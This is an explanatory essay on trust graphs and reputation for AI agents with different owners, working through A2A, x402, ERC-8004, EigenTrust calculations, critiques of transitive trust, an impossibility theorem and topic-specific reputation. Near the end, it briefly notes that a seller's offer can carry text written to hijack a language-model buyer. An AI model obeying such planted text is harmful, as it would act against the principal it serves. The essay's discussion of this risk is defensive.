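# Trust graphs and reputation in open societies of AI agents

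## Open societies of AI agents and the graph of who trusts whom

An open society of AI agents is a population of agents with different owners that anyone may join without permission. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as an AI system that makes plans and carries them out in settings where the steps aren't set in advance, such as phoning a restaurant or ordering goods from a web shop. Each agent acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. Most agents in such a society are strangers when they meet. A trust graph is a network that records which agents have found which others reliable, so that an agent can draw on other agents' experience before it deals with a stranger.

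Suppose a small Danish firm makes coffee machines and wants to sell them in South Korea. It tells its purchasing agent to buy a Korean translation of a 60-page manual. The agent finds three translation agents that advertise technical Korean, at $30, $45 and $120. Each has a different owner, and the purchasing agent has used none of them before. The cheapest may run a weaker model than it advertises. Any of them could translate the first ten pages carefully and rush the rest, or pass the unpublished manual to a competitor. A trial page would help a little, but a seller that suspects a trial has a reason to do that page well. If the translation is bad, there is no shared employer or platform to refund the money.

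Direct trust is an agent's estimate of another agent based on its own dealings with it. The purchasing agent has never bought from any of the three translators, so it must rely on reputation, an estimate based on what other agents report or reveal. A trust graph holds information for both kinds of estimate. Its nodes are agents, and an edge from agent *i* to agent *j* has a weight, such as a number between 0 and 1, for how far *i* trusts *j*. Edges have a direction because trust need not be mutual. No edge runs from the purchasing agent to any of the translators, but it may have shipped goods fifty times through a freight agent that has bought translations from the $45 seller. A path of two edges would then connect buyer and seller. Propagation means computing from such paths how far two strangers should trust each other.

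A weight on an edge means little unless one knows what the trust is for. In that path, the purchasing agent knows the freight agent as a good shipper, but that does not make the freight agent a good judge of translators. For this reason, Yu and Singh (2002), in *An Evidential Model of Distributed Reputation Management*, had each software agent keep two estimates of every acquaintance, one of how well it performs and one of how well it refers others to good performers. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, warn that a single overall score invites abuse across domains, since an agent can earn a good reputation in one trade and exploit it in another.

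### Identity, authorisation and verification

Engineers are working hard on the related question of how to establish who an agent is. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes it as a recurring theme at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* presents a draft scheme that ties an agent to a web domain through certificates and public logs. The purchasing agent could use it to confirm that the $30 translator belongs to the holder of a given domain. But a swindler can hold a domain too, so knowing who an agent is doesn't settle whether to trust it, a distinction Reyzelman (2026) illustrates in *Intent, Not Identity*.

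Identity still matters for trust, partly because a record of past conduct needs to be attached to something stable. Chan and colleagues add that strangers may deal more readily with an agent that has a known human or company behind it, because they would then have somebody to pursue if the agent harmed them. They compare this to a licence plate, which links a car to a driver, and stress that the link need not be public. An intermediary could hold the name and release it only for legal action.

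Authorisation determines what an agent may do. The Danish firm might let its purchasing agent spend up to $100, and let the chosen translator open the manual but no other file. These limits cap the damage, but the translator can still produce sixty pages of nonsense. Yu and Singh argued in 2002 that passwords, keys and certificates, which they called "hard security", have the same limitation, because a party can hold valid credentials and permissions and still use them badly. They treated reputation as the "soft" complement.

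Verification checks whether a particular piece of work was correct, while trust is a forecast about the next job. A buyer that can check work cheaply and completely has little need for trust. Translation is hard to check completely. The language model inside the purchasing agent may well read Korean, but checking sixty pages line by line could cost about as much as the translation, and no check of the text would reveal that the seller had leaked it. The buyer will probably check a few pages and rely on reputation for the rest.

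### Where the trust models come from

Stephen Marsh's 1994 doctoral thesis gave software agents a numerical notion of trust, with thresholds for deciding when to cooperate. This was unusual. According to Yu and Singh, agents in most multi-agent systems before 2000 either cooperated fully or competed under rules that made trustworthiness irrelevant. Yu and Singh wanted agents that could cope with fraud on large open networks with no authority that everyone accepts.

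Their model uses one agent's latest *H* dealings with another, each rated for quality from 0.0 to 1.0, and two thresholds borrowed from Marsh, a lower one ω and an upper one Ω. The share of dealings rated Ω or higher is the evidence for trustworthiness, m(T), the share rated ω or lower is the evidence against, m(¬T), and the rest is uncommitted. Suppose ω is 0.3 and Ω is 0.7, and of the purchasing agent's last ten shipments with the freight agent, seven scored at least 0.7, two scored 0.5 and one scored 0.2. Then m(T) = 0.7, m(¬T) = 0.1, and 0.2 is uncommitted. The purchasing agent trusts the freight agent if m(T) − m(¬T), here 0.6, reaches a threshold ρ that the purchasing agent has chosen. If it has had no dealings with the freight agent, it asks its neighbours, who either give their own ratings or refer it to other agents, along chains of up to six steps.

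The uncommitted share distinguishes a bad reputation from no reputation. A newcomer has m(T) = 0 and m(¬T) = 0, so all the weight is uncommitted. An agent with five good jobs and five bad ones also has a difference of zero between m(T) and m(¬T), but none of its weight is uncommitted. Yu and Singh argued that a Bayesian probability cannot distinguish the two cases, since it is one half in both. A Bayesian who keeps the whole distribution can tell them apart, so the objection applies to using a single number. The newcomer still fails any test with ρ above zero. This is the cold-start problem, in which the graph has no information about a new agent and gains none until the agent finds a first customer.

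The same question arose in peer-to-peer networks, where strangers run the computers. Zhang and colleagues name EigenTrust and PowerTrust as the classical systems for these networks. Both combine the ratings that peers give after dealing with each other into a global score for each peer, which is the same for every observer. Online marketplaces use a simpler system run by one company. eBay has let buyers and sellers rate each other since the 1990s, and it runs the site, stores the ratings and can expel cheats. In *What is ERC-8004?*, a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy, Singh (2026) argues that this arrangement fails for agents that work across companies and jurisdictions without a common operator.

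The old problem is harder for agents built on language models. Zhang and colleagues note that a file-sharing network mostly has to find out who holds a known object. A downloader who knows the file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents) can check the copy at once, but there is no such fingerprint for a request to analyse a dataset and write a report. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) compared the new agents with three decades of multi-agent research and marked trust and reputation as "absent" from them. That seems fair for the agents themselves, but it is less fair for the infrastructure around them, where developers began building a public registry for feedback in 2025.

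### What A2A, x402 and ERC-8004 record

A2A, short for Agent2Agent, handles discovery and messages. Google published it in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) lists the four objects it standardises: an Agent Card, a file at a fixed web address that gives an agent's skills and how to reach it; a Task, with an identifier, a history and a state such as "working" or "completed"; the Messages that pass between the two sides; and the Artifact that the task produces. The purchasing agent would have found "technical Korean" on the translators' cards, which the sellers write themselves. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains that a signature can show that a card comes from a recognised signer and that nobody has altered it. The signature does not show that the seller's claims are true. The buyer never sees the seller's model, memory or tools. The first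 draft of the *ERC-8004* standard (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) criticised A2A for assuming trust between the two agents.

x402 handles payments, and takes its name from 402, the web's status code for "payment required". The American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase released it in May 2025, by API Evangelist's account. Under x402's specification the buyer first asks for a resource, and the server answers with a price, a currency and a wallet address. The buyer repeats the request with a signed payment authorisation, and the server checks this and settles the payment on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. The buyer needs a wallet and no account, as Cloudflare's documentation points out, so two agents can trade without any prior registration. The settlement record contains a success flag, the payer's wallet, the network and a transaction number, through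 which anyone can look up the amount and the recipient. It has no field for the quality of the goods.

ERC-8004 is meant to fill the gap the other two leave. It is a draft standard that has been live on the Ethereum blockchain since 29 January 2026, and it defines three registries. In the Identity Registry, each agent is a transferable token that points to a file with its description, its contact points and, optionally, the kinds of trust evidence it supports. The Reputation Registry stores feedback as a signed number, up to two tags for what the number measures (such as uptime or success rate), and an optional link to a longer file that can include proof of an x402 payment. The Validation Registry is meant to cover verification by holding independent checks of particular jobs, scored from 0 to 100, by validators that might rerun the work or examine a cryptographic proof. But Xiong, Li and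 colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found no deployment of this registry on the main networks by 13 May 2026, and Singh reported in September that the developers had withdrawn it for rework. The other two registries have grown fast. Xiong and colleagues counted more than 170,000 registered agents on three blockchains by mid-May, although most of the entries were placeholders.

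Two design choices make ERC-8004 closer to a raw trust graph than to a rating site. First, its Reputation Registry stores individual entries and leaves each reader to weigh them instead of publishing an official score, partly because participants in the early discussion feared that a single aggregate number would invite gaming and monopoly. Second, the registry lets almost anyone leave feedback. In the first draft, a seller had to authorise a client before the client could do so. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site kept that rule but described it as only a partial defence against spam. The deployed version drops the rule, so any wallet may rate any agent unless the wallet belongs to that agent's owner or operators. Sellers can no longer block feedback from unhappy customers, but wallets that have never bought anything can also post ratings. Clients don't need to register, so many edges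 in this graph start from a wallet address rather than a known agent.

### What can serve as an edge

A rating is the most direct kind of edge because it states an opinion of the seller, but it proves only that the holder of some wallet published a number. The rater may never have dealt with the seller, or may have an interest in the result and be using a second wallet. Xiong and colleagues found signs of coordinated fake reviewing on all three blockchains. Even honest ratings can be hard to compare, because a 95 for uptime and a 95 for accuracy measure different things. For a translator, only the accuracy rating matters much.

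An endorsement is a statement vouching for an agent without reference to any one job. The freight agent might tell the purchasing agent to try the $45 translator, much as one of Yu and Singh's agents refers a question to a neighbour. The value of an endorsement depends on what the endorser knows and exactly what it vouches for. In the "web of trust" of the encryption program PGP, people sign each other's keys to confirm that a key belongs to a certain person, not that the person is honest. Endorsers also tend to risk little, unless they lose something when the agent they endorsed misbehaves.

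A payment is harder to dismiss, since money moved. But an x402 buyer pays before seeing the work, so a single payment shows at most that the buyer expected it to be worth the price. Repeat payments from the same buyer are better evidence, because by then the buyer has seen the seller's earlier work. Observers can match payments to agents through the payout wallet that ERC-8004 attaches to each identity, but they cannot tell from the ledger alone whether a payment came from a satisfied customer or from another wallet the seller controls.

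In A2A, a completed task is among the weakest evidence for trusting an agent. The agent that does the work also reports its status, so "completed" means only that the translator declared itself finished. The task record also normally stays with the two parties, where no third agent can consult it. A completed task becomes strong evidence only when somebody independent has checked the result, which the missing Validation Registry was meant to support.

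Combining the kinds helps. Singh recommends giving weight to ratings that come with a payment receipt, because the receipt ties the rating to a real transaction. Suppose the $30 translator has two hundred ratings averaging 98, all from wallets unknown to the purchasing agent and none with a receipt. The $120 translator has three ratings of about 90, each with a receipt, and one is from the freight agent. A plain average favours the first translator, but the purchasing agent would do better with the second because it has some reason to believe the freight agent. It must still decide whether to believe the other two raters.

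## How trust is propagated from one agent to another

The purchasing agent knows only one of the three agents that rated the $120 translator. To judge the other two, it could look up who trusts them, then who trusts those agents, and so on until it reaches agents it has dealt with. EigenTrust does this for a whole network at once. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed it to keep decoy files out of file-sharing networks (*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, 2003), and designers of agent networks still borrow from it.

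### From ratings to scores

The calculation starts from direct trust. Each agent *i* counts its satisfactory and unsatisfactory dealings with each agent *j* and takes the difference, s_ij. These raw numbers are easy to abuse, since an agent could report a difference of a million for a friend. EigenTrust therefore sets negative values to zero and divides each value by the agent's total:

c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σ_k max(s_ik, 0)

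Every agent now has one unit of trust to hand out, however large the numbers it reports. Take a network of four agents. A has had ten good dealings with B and one bad one, a difference of 9. It has had four good dealings with C and one bad one, a difference of 3, and it has never met D. A's unit therefore splits into 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C. B divides its trust equally between C and D, C trusts only D, and D trusts only A. These shares form a matrix, which the paper calls *C* (no relation to agent C), with one row for each agent that gives trust:

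| | to A | to B | to C | to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from A | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| from B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| from C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| from D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Normalising discards information, as Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge. A's trust in D would be zero whether A had never dealt with D or D had cheated A ten times. Yu and Singh's uncommitted share preserved that distinction. The normalised shares are also relative, so C may give D its full unit of trust after a hundred good dealings or after only one.

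Next, A asks its acquaintances about D and weights each answer by its trust in whoever gives it. B's answer contributes 0.75 × 0.5 and C's contributes 0.25 × 1, for a total of 0.625. Multiplying by *C*ᵀ (the matrix with its rows and columns swapped) does this sum for all agents at once, and each further multiplication adds the opinions of agents one link further away. After many rounds, the result here approaches 0.296 for A, 0.222 for B, 0.185 for C and 0.296 for D, whichever agent asks. Another multiplication leaves these numbers unchanged, so they form an eigenvector of *C*ᵀ, which gives the algorithm its name.

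Two problems remain. A group of agents that trust only each other would hold on to any trust that reached it, and an agent that has rated nobody has no row in the matrix. EigenTrust handles both with a set of pre-trusted agents. A vector *p*, whose entries add up to 1, gives each of them a share of the starting trust. An agent without positive ratings gets *p* as its row, and every round sends a fraction *a* of all trust back to *p*:

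t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

One can solve this equation by starting with t = p, computing the right-hand side, and substituting the result for t until t barely changes. On a simulated network of 1,000 peers, this took fewer than ten rounds.

Suppose that *a* is 0.2 and all of *p* is on A. After the first round, A has 0.2, B has 0.6, C has 0.2 and D has 0. After the second, D has risen to 0.4 and B has fallen to 0.12. The scores eventually settle at about 0.380 for A, 0.228 for B, 0.167 for C and 0.225 for D. These values satisfy the equation for every agent. For example, D's score is 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.228 + 1 × 0.167), which is 0.225.

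### Why a stranger scores almost as well as a partner

D's score nearly equals B's, even though A has never dealt with D and places three quarters of its trust in B. Picturing a walker that moves through the graph helps explain why. At each step, the walker has an 80% chance of following an edge, chosen in proportion to the weights, and a 20% chance of jumping back to an agent drawn from *p*, which here is always A. An agent's score is the long-run share of time the walker spends at that agent. Google's PageRank ranked web pages with the same kind of walk.

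For every visit to A, the walker makes an average of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 visits to B. It can reach D by three routes: through B (0.24 visits), through C (0.16), and through B and then C (0.192), for a total of 0.592. D gets almost as many visits as B despite being farther from A, because every path out of A leads to D unless the walker jumps home first, while the walker can reach B only from A.

Both of the agents that A trusts also trust D, which is evidence that D is trustworthy, but the evidence is weak if C has dealt with D only once. D's score of 0.225 does not mean that D has a 22.5% probability of being honest, because the scores add up to 1 and the average score therefore halves when the network doubles in size.

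D's score also depends heavily on *a*, which Kamvar and colleagues require only to be a constant below 1. At *a* = 0.5, the walker takes one step on average before it jumps home, instead of four. D's score then drops to 0.113, while B's is still 0.209. A designer who wants strangers to count for less can raise *a*, but will then learn less about agents further away.

The simulation included 63 honest peers, three of them pre-trusted, and a growing number of malicious peers that always served bad files. As the malicious share rose to 70% of the network, bad downloads stayed at around 10%, and honest peers' mistakes alone would cause 5%. That result is impressive, but the conditions were favorable. The malicious peers did not know each other in advance, the pre-trusted peers were honest by design, and the simulation assumed that nobody tampered with the calculation. In practice, several other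 peers would compute each peer's score and settle disagreements by majority vote, which a coalition of over 40% of the network could corrupt. Work such as translation is also harder to check than a file, so ratings will be less reliable for agents than for file-sharing peers.

### One score for everyone, or one for each observer

The vector *p* decides from whose standpoint the scores are computed. With all of *p* on A, the result is A's personalised score for every other agent, a method known as personalised PageRank. Moving *p* to another agent gives different scores on exactly the same graph:

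| All of *p* on | A's score | B's score | C's score | D's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.380 | 0.228 | 0.167 | 0.225 |
| B | 0.219 | 0.331 | 0.176 | 0.274 |
| C | 0.243 | 0.146 | 0.307 | 0.304 |
| D | 0.304 | 0.182 | 0.134 | 0.380 |
| all four equally | 0.286 | 0.222 | 0.196 | 0.296 |

Each observer's own score is high because the walker keeps returning to that observer, and the observer has no use for it. The differences between the other scores matter more. A scores B slightly higher than D, while C scores D twice as high as B.

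The last row is a global score, which is exactly the average of the four rows above it. As long as every agent has rated somebody, a global score is the average of the personalised scores of the agents that *p* is divided among. If *p* covers only the three founders of a network, the "global" score is the founders' view of everyone else.

Somebody therefore has to choose the pre-trusted peers. Kamvar and colleagues call these peers essential, warn against including any that belong to a malicious group, and suggest picking very few, such as the people who designed the network. That was reasonable for a file-sharing program with known authors. ERC-8004 has no set of pre-trusted agents that all its users accept, so personalised scores suit it better.

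Personalized trust scores require a separate calculation for every observer. A seller has as many reputations as there are observers, so it cannot advertise a single number. If a new buyer puts all of *p* on itself and has rated nobody, its row in the matrix is also *p*, and all the trust stays with the buyer. It has to use scores calculated from another agent's standpoint until it has some experience.

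Some designs mix the two. Kamvar and colleagues suggest that a peer combine the global vector t with its own row c of the matrix, as d × t + (1 − d) × c, so that it can mark down a peer that has served it badly but everyone else well. With d = 0.5 and the global scores in the last row of the table, A would give B 0.486 and D 0.148. The gap is much wider than in A's personalised scores because A's own dealings now count for half of each score.

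*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) specifies a similar mixture for AI agents that vote on what to admit to a shared knowledge base. An agent's voting weight is γr + (1 − γ)t, where t is its EigenTrust score and r is its own success rate, calculated as (successes + 1) / (successes + failures + 2) before older evidence is discounted. In a simulation with 100 agents that followed fixed types of behaviour, weighting votes by reputation raised the precision of decisions by 3.2 percentage points under moderate adversity and by 6.9 points under heavy adversity. However, r lies between 0 and 1, while the t values of all 100 agents add up to 1 and so average 0.01, which means t will hardly affect the vote unless the designer rescales it.

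Johnson also departs from EigenTrust when an agent has no positive ratings to give. The agent's row then spreads trust equally over all agents instead of returning it to the pre-trusted ones. This small difference could matter in an open society because every identity receives a little trust, including one registered a minute ago.

### Whether trust carries over to a stranger

All of these calculations assume that trust is at least partly transitive: if A trusts B and B trusts D, then A has some reason to trust D. Kamvar and colleagues justify this by arguing that a peer that serves genuine files will probably report its ratings truthfully too. It is plausible that a peer honest about files is also honest about ratings, but a good recommendation also takes judgement. A reader commenting on *scaling networks of trust*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, described meeting people who seemed too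 guileless to deceive anybody and were easy to deceive for the same reason.

The cognitive scientists Rino Falcone and Cristiano Castelfranchi challenged the assumption that if X trusts Y and Y trusts Z, then X should trust Z. Their paper appeared in *Trust in Agent Societies* (2010), a workshop volume from the AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems. In their account, trust always concerns a task, and X trusts Y with a task if X's combined confidence in Y's ability, Y's willingness and the outside circumstances passes a threshold. Suppose X trusts Y as a doctor, and Y trusts Z as a mechanic. X should take a car to Z only if X also believes that Y can tell a good mechanic from a bad one, which Y's skill as a doctor does not show.

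Even when the task stays the same, X can infer that it should trust Z from its trust in Y only if X knows that Y trusts Z, both apply the same threshold for trust, and X believes that being good at the task makes Y a good judge of others who do it. Falcone and Castelfranchi consider this last belief reasonable but not necessarily true. A good translator may well be able to spot a poor translation, but it may never have hired anyone.

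Trust in an agent's willingness transfers less easily than trust in its ability. Z may do excellent work for Y because they are friends, or because Y's trust makes Z try harder, and neither reason necessarily applies to X. Falcone and Castelfranchi concede that the problem shrinks if Z works for money, because X can become another client. That covers most, but not all, trade between agents with different owners. A translator might still take more care with work for a freight agent that orders every week than for a coffee-machine maker that orders once.

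Subcontracting also makes it harder to propagate trust, and language-model agents can subcontract very easily. Suppose John trusts Mary to organise a conference, and Mary has Peter run the registration. This doesn't mean John should hire Peter directly, because Mary may have been quietly correcting Peter's mistakes. The edge from Mary to Peter in the trust graph only records how well Peter works under Mary.

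People seem to trust friends of friends much less than friends. *The transitivity of trust*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that if a friend has a 1% chance of letting you down and judges others as reliably as you do, a friend's friend should have about a 2% chance. Yet most people would feel much less safe if a friend passed their secret on. The post relies on intuition rather than data, but the intuition seems right. *The Topology of Communities of Trust* argues that few communities come close to the ideal in which everyone's trust is mutual and transitive, and that those that do tend to have three to fifteen members.

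Researchers in computer security object for a different reason. *Why isn't trust transitive?* describes the danger that B can add to the things A relies on without A deciding to rely on them. In security, trusting a party means being exposed to it, so Christianson (2013) argues in *Living in an Impossible World* that the less users have to trust, the better, and calls involuntary transitivity corrosive. In the example, A chose to trust B and C, and the algorithm added D. A can still decline if the score only suggests D as a candidate, but if A's software buys from whoever scores well, B and C have in effect decided where A's money goes.

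A chain of trust can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose half of all translators are good, and each buyer recommends a good one 60% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time. One recommendation raises the odds that a translator is good from 1:1 to 3:1, and a second, independent one raises them to 9:1. If the second buyer is only repeating the first, the odds should stay at 3:1. EigenTrust cannot mark an edge as second-hand. Normalising limits the effect, because B has only one unit of trust to give, whatever its reasons. But suppose B has never dealt with D and has merely copied C's opinion. If B had given its whole unit to C instead, D's score would be 0.193 rather than 0.225, and C's would be 0.241 rather than 0.167.

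### Discounts and separate edges for referrals

One response to objections against propagating trust is to make it weaken with distance. EigenTrust with *a* = 0.2 multiplies a path's contribution by 0.8 at each step, so a chain of five links keeps about a third of its weight and a chain of ten about a tenth. This discount is crude because it is the same whether the agent in the middle judges others well or badly. It also doesn't adjust for a change of task along the chain.

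A more direct solution is to store a separate edge for referrals, as Yu and Singh did. The walker would follow referral edges on every step except the last, where it would follow an edge for the work itself. If A considers B a good judge and C a poor one, A can ignore C's recommendations. On the first round of asking, D would get 0.5 instead of 0.625, and A could still buy from C.

A referral edge has to measure how well the recommender judges workers, as well as whether it is sincere. Falcone and Castelfranchi credit the computer scientist Audun Jøsang with separating trust in a recommender from trust in a worker, but object that his model considers only the recommender's sincerity. A sincere recommender can still misjudge the workers it recommends.

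An adviser's past agreement with a buyer reflects both its sincerity and its judgement. In the same AAMAS volume, Joshua Gorner and Robin Cohen describe a model for electronic markets in which a buyer compares an adviser's ratings with its own for sellers both have used. Without the model's discount for old ratings, the adviser's score is (agreements + 1) / (comparisons + 2). If the purchasing agent and the freight agent compare ten ratings and agree on eight, the freight agent scores 9/12, or 0.75.

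Such edges take a long time to learn. To be 95% confident that the error is at most 0.2, the model's formula requires about 46 comparisons before the buyer relies on this score alone. With only ten, the score gets a weight of roughly 0.22, and the remaining weight goes to how often the adviser agrees with the majority of raters. Few agents will have 46 ratings in common with a given stranger's customers, so referral trust in a young network would mostly measure agreement with the majority, which is a poor guide if many of the raters are fake.

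### An impossibility result

Better edges still leave open how a system should combine them. Andersen, Borgs and colleagues (2008), in *Trust-Based Recommendation Systems*, asked which sensible properties a method of propagation can have at the same time. In their setting, some agents have an opinion on one item, such as the $45 translator, and vote + or −. The system uses the votes and the trust edges to give every other agent a recommendation of +, − or 0, where 0 means no advice either way. They propose five axioms:

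1. *Symmetry.* Agents' names make no difference, only the shape of the graph and the votes. If every + vote becomes − and every − vote becomes +, the recommendations flip as well.
2. *Positive response.* If an agent's recommendation is 0 or +, and it gains an edge to a newly added agent that votes +, its recommendation is then +.
3. *Independence of irrelevant stuff.* An agent's recommendation does not depend on agents that it cannot reach along trust edges, or on whom the voters trust.
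4. *Neighbourhood consensus.* Suppose that an agent without a vote trusts only agents that vote +, and that those agents have no links to anyone else. If it starts to vote + itself, no other agent's recommendation changes.
5. *Transitivity.* An agent "trusts group X more than group Y" if it would get a + when all of X votes +, all of Y votes − and nobody else votes. If an agent trusts X more than Y, and Y more than Z, then it trusts X more than Z. The three groups have no members in common.

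Andersen and colleagues proved that no system satisfies all five axioms on every graph, although any four can be satisfied together. The fifth axiom, transitivity, requires a consistent ranking of groups. This differs from the transitivity that Falcone and Castelfranchi criticize, so the theorem does not rule out trust passing from friend to friend.

The proof needs only one small graph, in which an agent *s* trusts four agents in X, three in Y and two in Z, and each of the three in Y trusts one further member of Z who has no other links. If X votes + and Y votes −, the third axiom removes the links out of Y. *s* then has four + votes against three − votes, so it gets a + by the first two axioms. If Y votes + and Z votes −, *s* has three + votes against two − votes and again gets a +. By transitivity, *s* should then trust X more than Z. But when X votes + and Z votes −, the members of Y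 don't vote, and each trusts only an agent that votes −, so by the fourth axiom they count as − votes too. *s* then has four + votes against five − votes and gets a −, which contradicts transitivity.

The conflict arises because the agents a group trusts affect a recommendation only when the group itself doesn't vote. Andersen and colleagues keep that feature and replace the fifth axiom with two others. *Trust propagation* says that if *u* has *k* edges to a non-voter *v*, and *v* has *k* edges to other agents, then redirecting *u*'s edges from *v* to those agents doesn't change any recommendation. *Scale invariance* says that copying all of an agent's outgoing edges the same number of times doesn't change any recommendation either. Normalising has the same effect in EigenTrust.

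Exactly one system satisfies the first four axioms and these two. It uses a random walk that starts at *s*, follows the edges and stops at the first agent that has voted. The system gives *s* a + if the walk is more likely to stop at a + vote than at a − vote.

The first-voter rule resembles personalised PageRank, but the two can produce opposite recommendations. Suppose C votes against a translator, D votes for it, and A wants a recommendation. Starting from A, the walker reaches C first with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, so the first-voter rule gives A a negative recommendation. Personalised PageRank instead adds up the scores of the voters on each side. D's score of 0.225 exceeds C's 0.167, so A gets a positive recommendation. Under PageRank, the walker continues from C to D even though C has an opinion, which breaks the third axiom. The first-voter rule seems better when C has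 actually used the translator, because C's trust in D is then irrelevant.

Letting voters' edges count also gives agents a reason to lie about whom they trust. If D withdrew its trust from A and gave it all to C, the walker would move back and forth between C and D until its next jump. D's personalised score from A would rise from 0.225 to 0.329, and B's would fall to 0.120, though nobody's work had changed. Andersen and colleagues showed that their first-voter system is immune to this. A group that wants a + for some item can do no better than vote + and report its trust honestly, no matter how many extra agents it invents. The walker can still reach a dishonest voter and return a dishonest answer. In personalised PageRank, agents can also use fake identities to exploit the counting of voters' edges, which is one reason for the interest in scores based on maximum flow.

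### A separate reputation for each topic

In all of these systems, A's trust in B as a shipper can end up as trust in a translator. Seliuchenko (2026), in *TrustFlow*, tries to prevent this by replacing the single number with a vector. In the simpler version, the vector has one entry for each field, such as medicine or law. In the main version it has 384 entries and lies in the space that a language model uses to represent the meaning of text, where texts on similar subjects lie close together. Each edge *i* → *j* also has a vector, e_ij, for the subject of that job. An agent's reputation R_j then follows from

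R_j = 0.85 × Σ_i w_ij f(R_i, e_ij) + 0.15 × T_j + O_j

The 0.85 corresponds to 1 − *a* in EigenTrust, and w_ij is again a normalised weight. T_j is a starting value based on what agent *j* publishes about itself, and O_j is credit from outside the network, such as the standing of the agent's website. The new element is *f*, a gate that sets how much of the sender's reputation passes along the edge. In one version, *f* passes only the part that matches the subject of the job.

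Suppose the freight agent has a reputation of 0.9 in shipping and 0.1 in translation. When it hires another shipper, 0.9 enters the sum, and when it hires a translator, only 0.1 does. A buyer's query is also a vector, so the system can take its dot product with each agent's reputation and rank the agents by the result. A search for Korean technical translation would favour agents with a record in that field over famous agents without one.

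This gate handles the case of the doctor who recommends a mechanic, but it assumes that those who do a task well can judge others who do it, which Falcone and Castelfranchi questioned. The freight agent has bought translations for years and may be the best judge of translators in the network, but the gate gives its opinion almost no weight because the agent sells none itself. A separate referral edge would serve the purchasing agent better here.

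Seliuchenko tested TrustFlow on 50 invented agents in eight fields. The agents were connected by 70 edges with a known subject, 14 of which counted triple because one agent had paid another, and 612 "blind" edges whose content was hidden. Blind edges counted for less, and their subject was guessed to be halfway between the two agents' profiles. Seliuchenko ran ten search queries and measured the share of the top five results that belonged to the right field. With the gate in the example, that share was 68% on the 70 known edges and 78% with the blind ones added. A different gate reached 98%, but that test used a graph with 156 known edges and also counted an agent's secondary field as correct. Four simulated attacks, including rings of agents that boosted each other, changed the 78% result by at most 4 points.

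Ten queries with five results each give only 50 results, so each is worth 2 percentage points, and the worst attack reduced the number of correct results by two. More seriously, a result counted as correct if the agent worked in the right field, whether or not its work was any good. A search of the agents' own descriptions might have done nearly as well, but Seliuchenko does not report one for comparison. The test therefore supports the claim that reputation can stay within its topic, but it provides little evidence about whether TrustFlow finds agents that deserve to be trusted.

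The number of known edges mattered more than the choice of gate. Increasing the number of known edges from 70 to 156 with the same gate raised the share of correct results from 68% to 78%. Seliuchenko advises networks to collect more interactions with a known subject before refining the algorithm. This is difficult for agents that deal through A2A because their task records are normally private.

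## How a trust score decides who is seen and who is dealt with

Once the purchasing agent has a trust score for each translator, it needs a gate, which is a rule that turns a score into a decision. The harshest gate hides low-scoring agents from the buyer. A milder one lists every agent but puts the trusted ones first. A gate can also set a minimum score for contact, cap the money or data that an agent with a low score can put at risk, or require somebody to approve that agent's work before it takes effect.

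Hiding and ranking govern visibility, which is whether the buyer notices an agent. The other gates govern interaction, which is how far the buyer relies on the agent. The standard for visibility should be lower because mistakes about it do less harm. A buyer wastes only a few seconds of computing by reading a bad translator's offer, but may lose money and a confidential manual by hiring the translator. Reading still carries some risk for a language-model agent, since an offer can contain text written to hijack it. If one strict threshold governs both visibility and interaction, the buyer never sees the middling agents that it could safely use for minor work.

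### How reliable an agent has to be

Suppose the Danish firm needs a Korean label for its coffee machines. A good translation leaves the firm $2 better off than no deal, and a bad one costs it $18 because it has to reprint the labels. Call the gain *g*, the loss *l* and the probability of good work *p*. On average the deal brings *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*, which is positive only if

*p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*)

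Here the threshold is 18/20, or 0.9. A translator that does good work 70% of the time would bring an average loss of $4 (0.7 × $2 − 0.3 × $18 = −$4).

Now suppose the text is for the firm's web shop, where the firm can correct a mistake within minutes. The gain is still $2, but the loss is only $2, so the threshold falls to 0.5 and the same translator brings an average profit of $0.80. It should therefore appear in the purchasing agent's search results and get small jobs like this one, but not the labels.

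A "small" order has to be one where little can go wrong. Ordering a tenth as many labels might cut the gain to $0.20 and the loss to $1.80, but the threshold would still be 0.9. A cap lowers the threshold only if it reduces the loss by a larger proportion than the gain. The buyer can do this by paying only after checking the work, withholding confidential pages, or choosing work it can undo.

Supervision also reduces the loss. If a reviewer catches nine in ten bad labels before printing, and a mistake caught in time costs nothing, the expected value of hiring the 70% translator is 0.7 × $2 − 0.3 × 0.1 × $18 = $0.86. The buyer should hire it if the review costs less than $0.86. Outside review is too expensive for very small purchases. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, studied 66 million x402 payments from March to August 2026 and found a median of $0.01. They note that services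 that hold a payment until an evaluator approves the work can have minimums of around $1.00.

### From a score to a probability

The threshold applies to a probability, so it can't be applied directly to a propagated trust score, which is not a probability. EigenTrust's scores are shares of a fixed total, and other scores are simple counts. Nostr, a social network without a central operator, has an app called Coracle that scores strangers for each user. According to Damus, which makes another Nostr app, Coracle counts how many of the accounts a user follows also follow the stranger, with a penalty for each that has muted the stranger. A score of 12 may be encouraging, but it can't be compared with a probability of 0.9.

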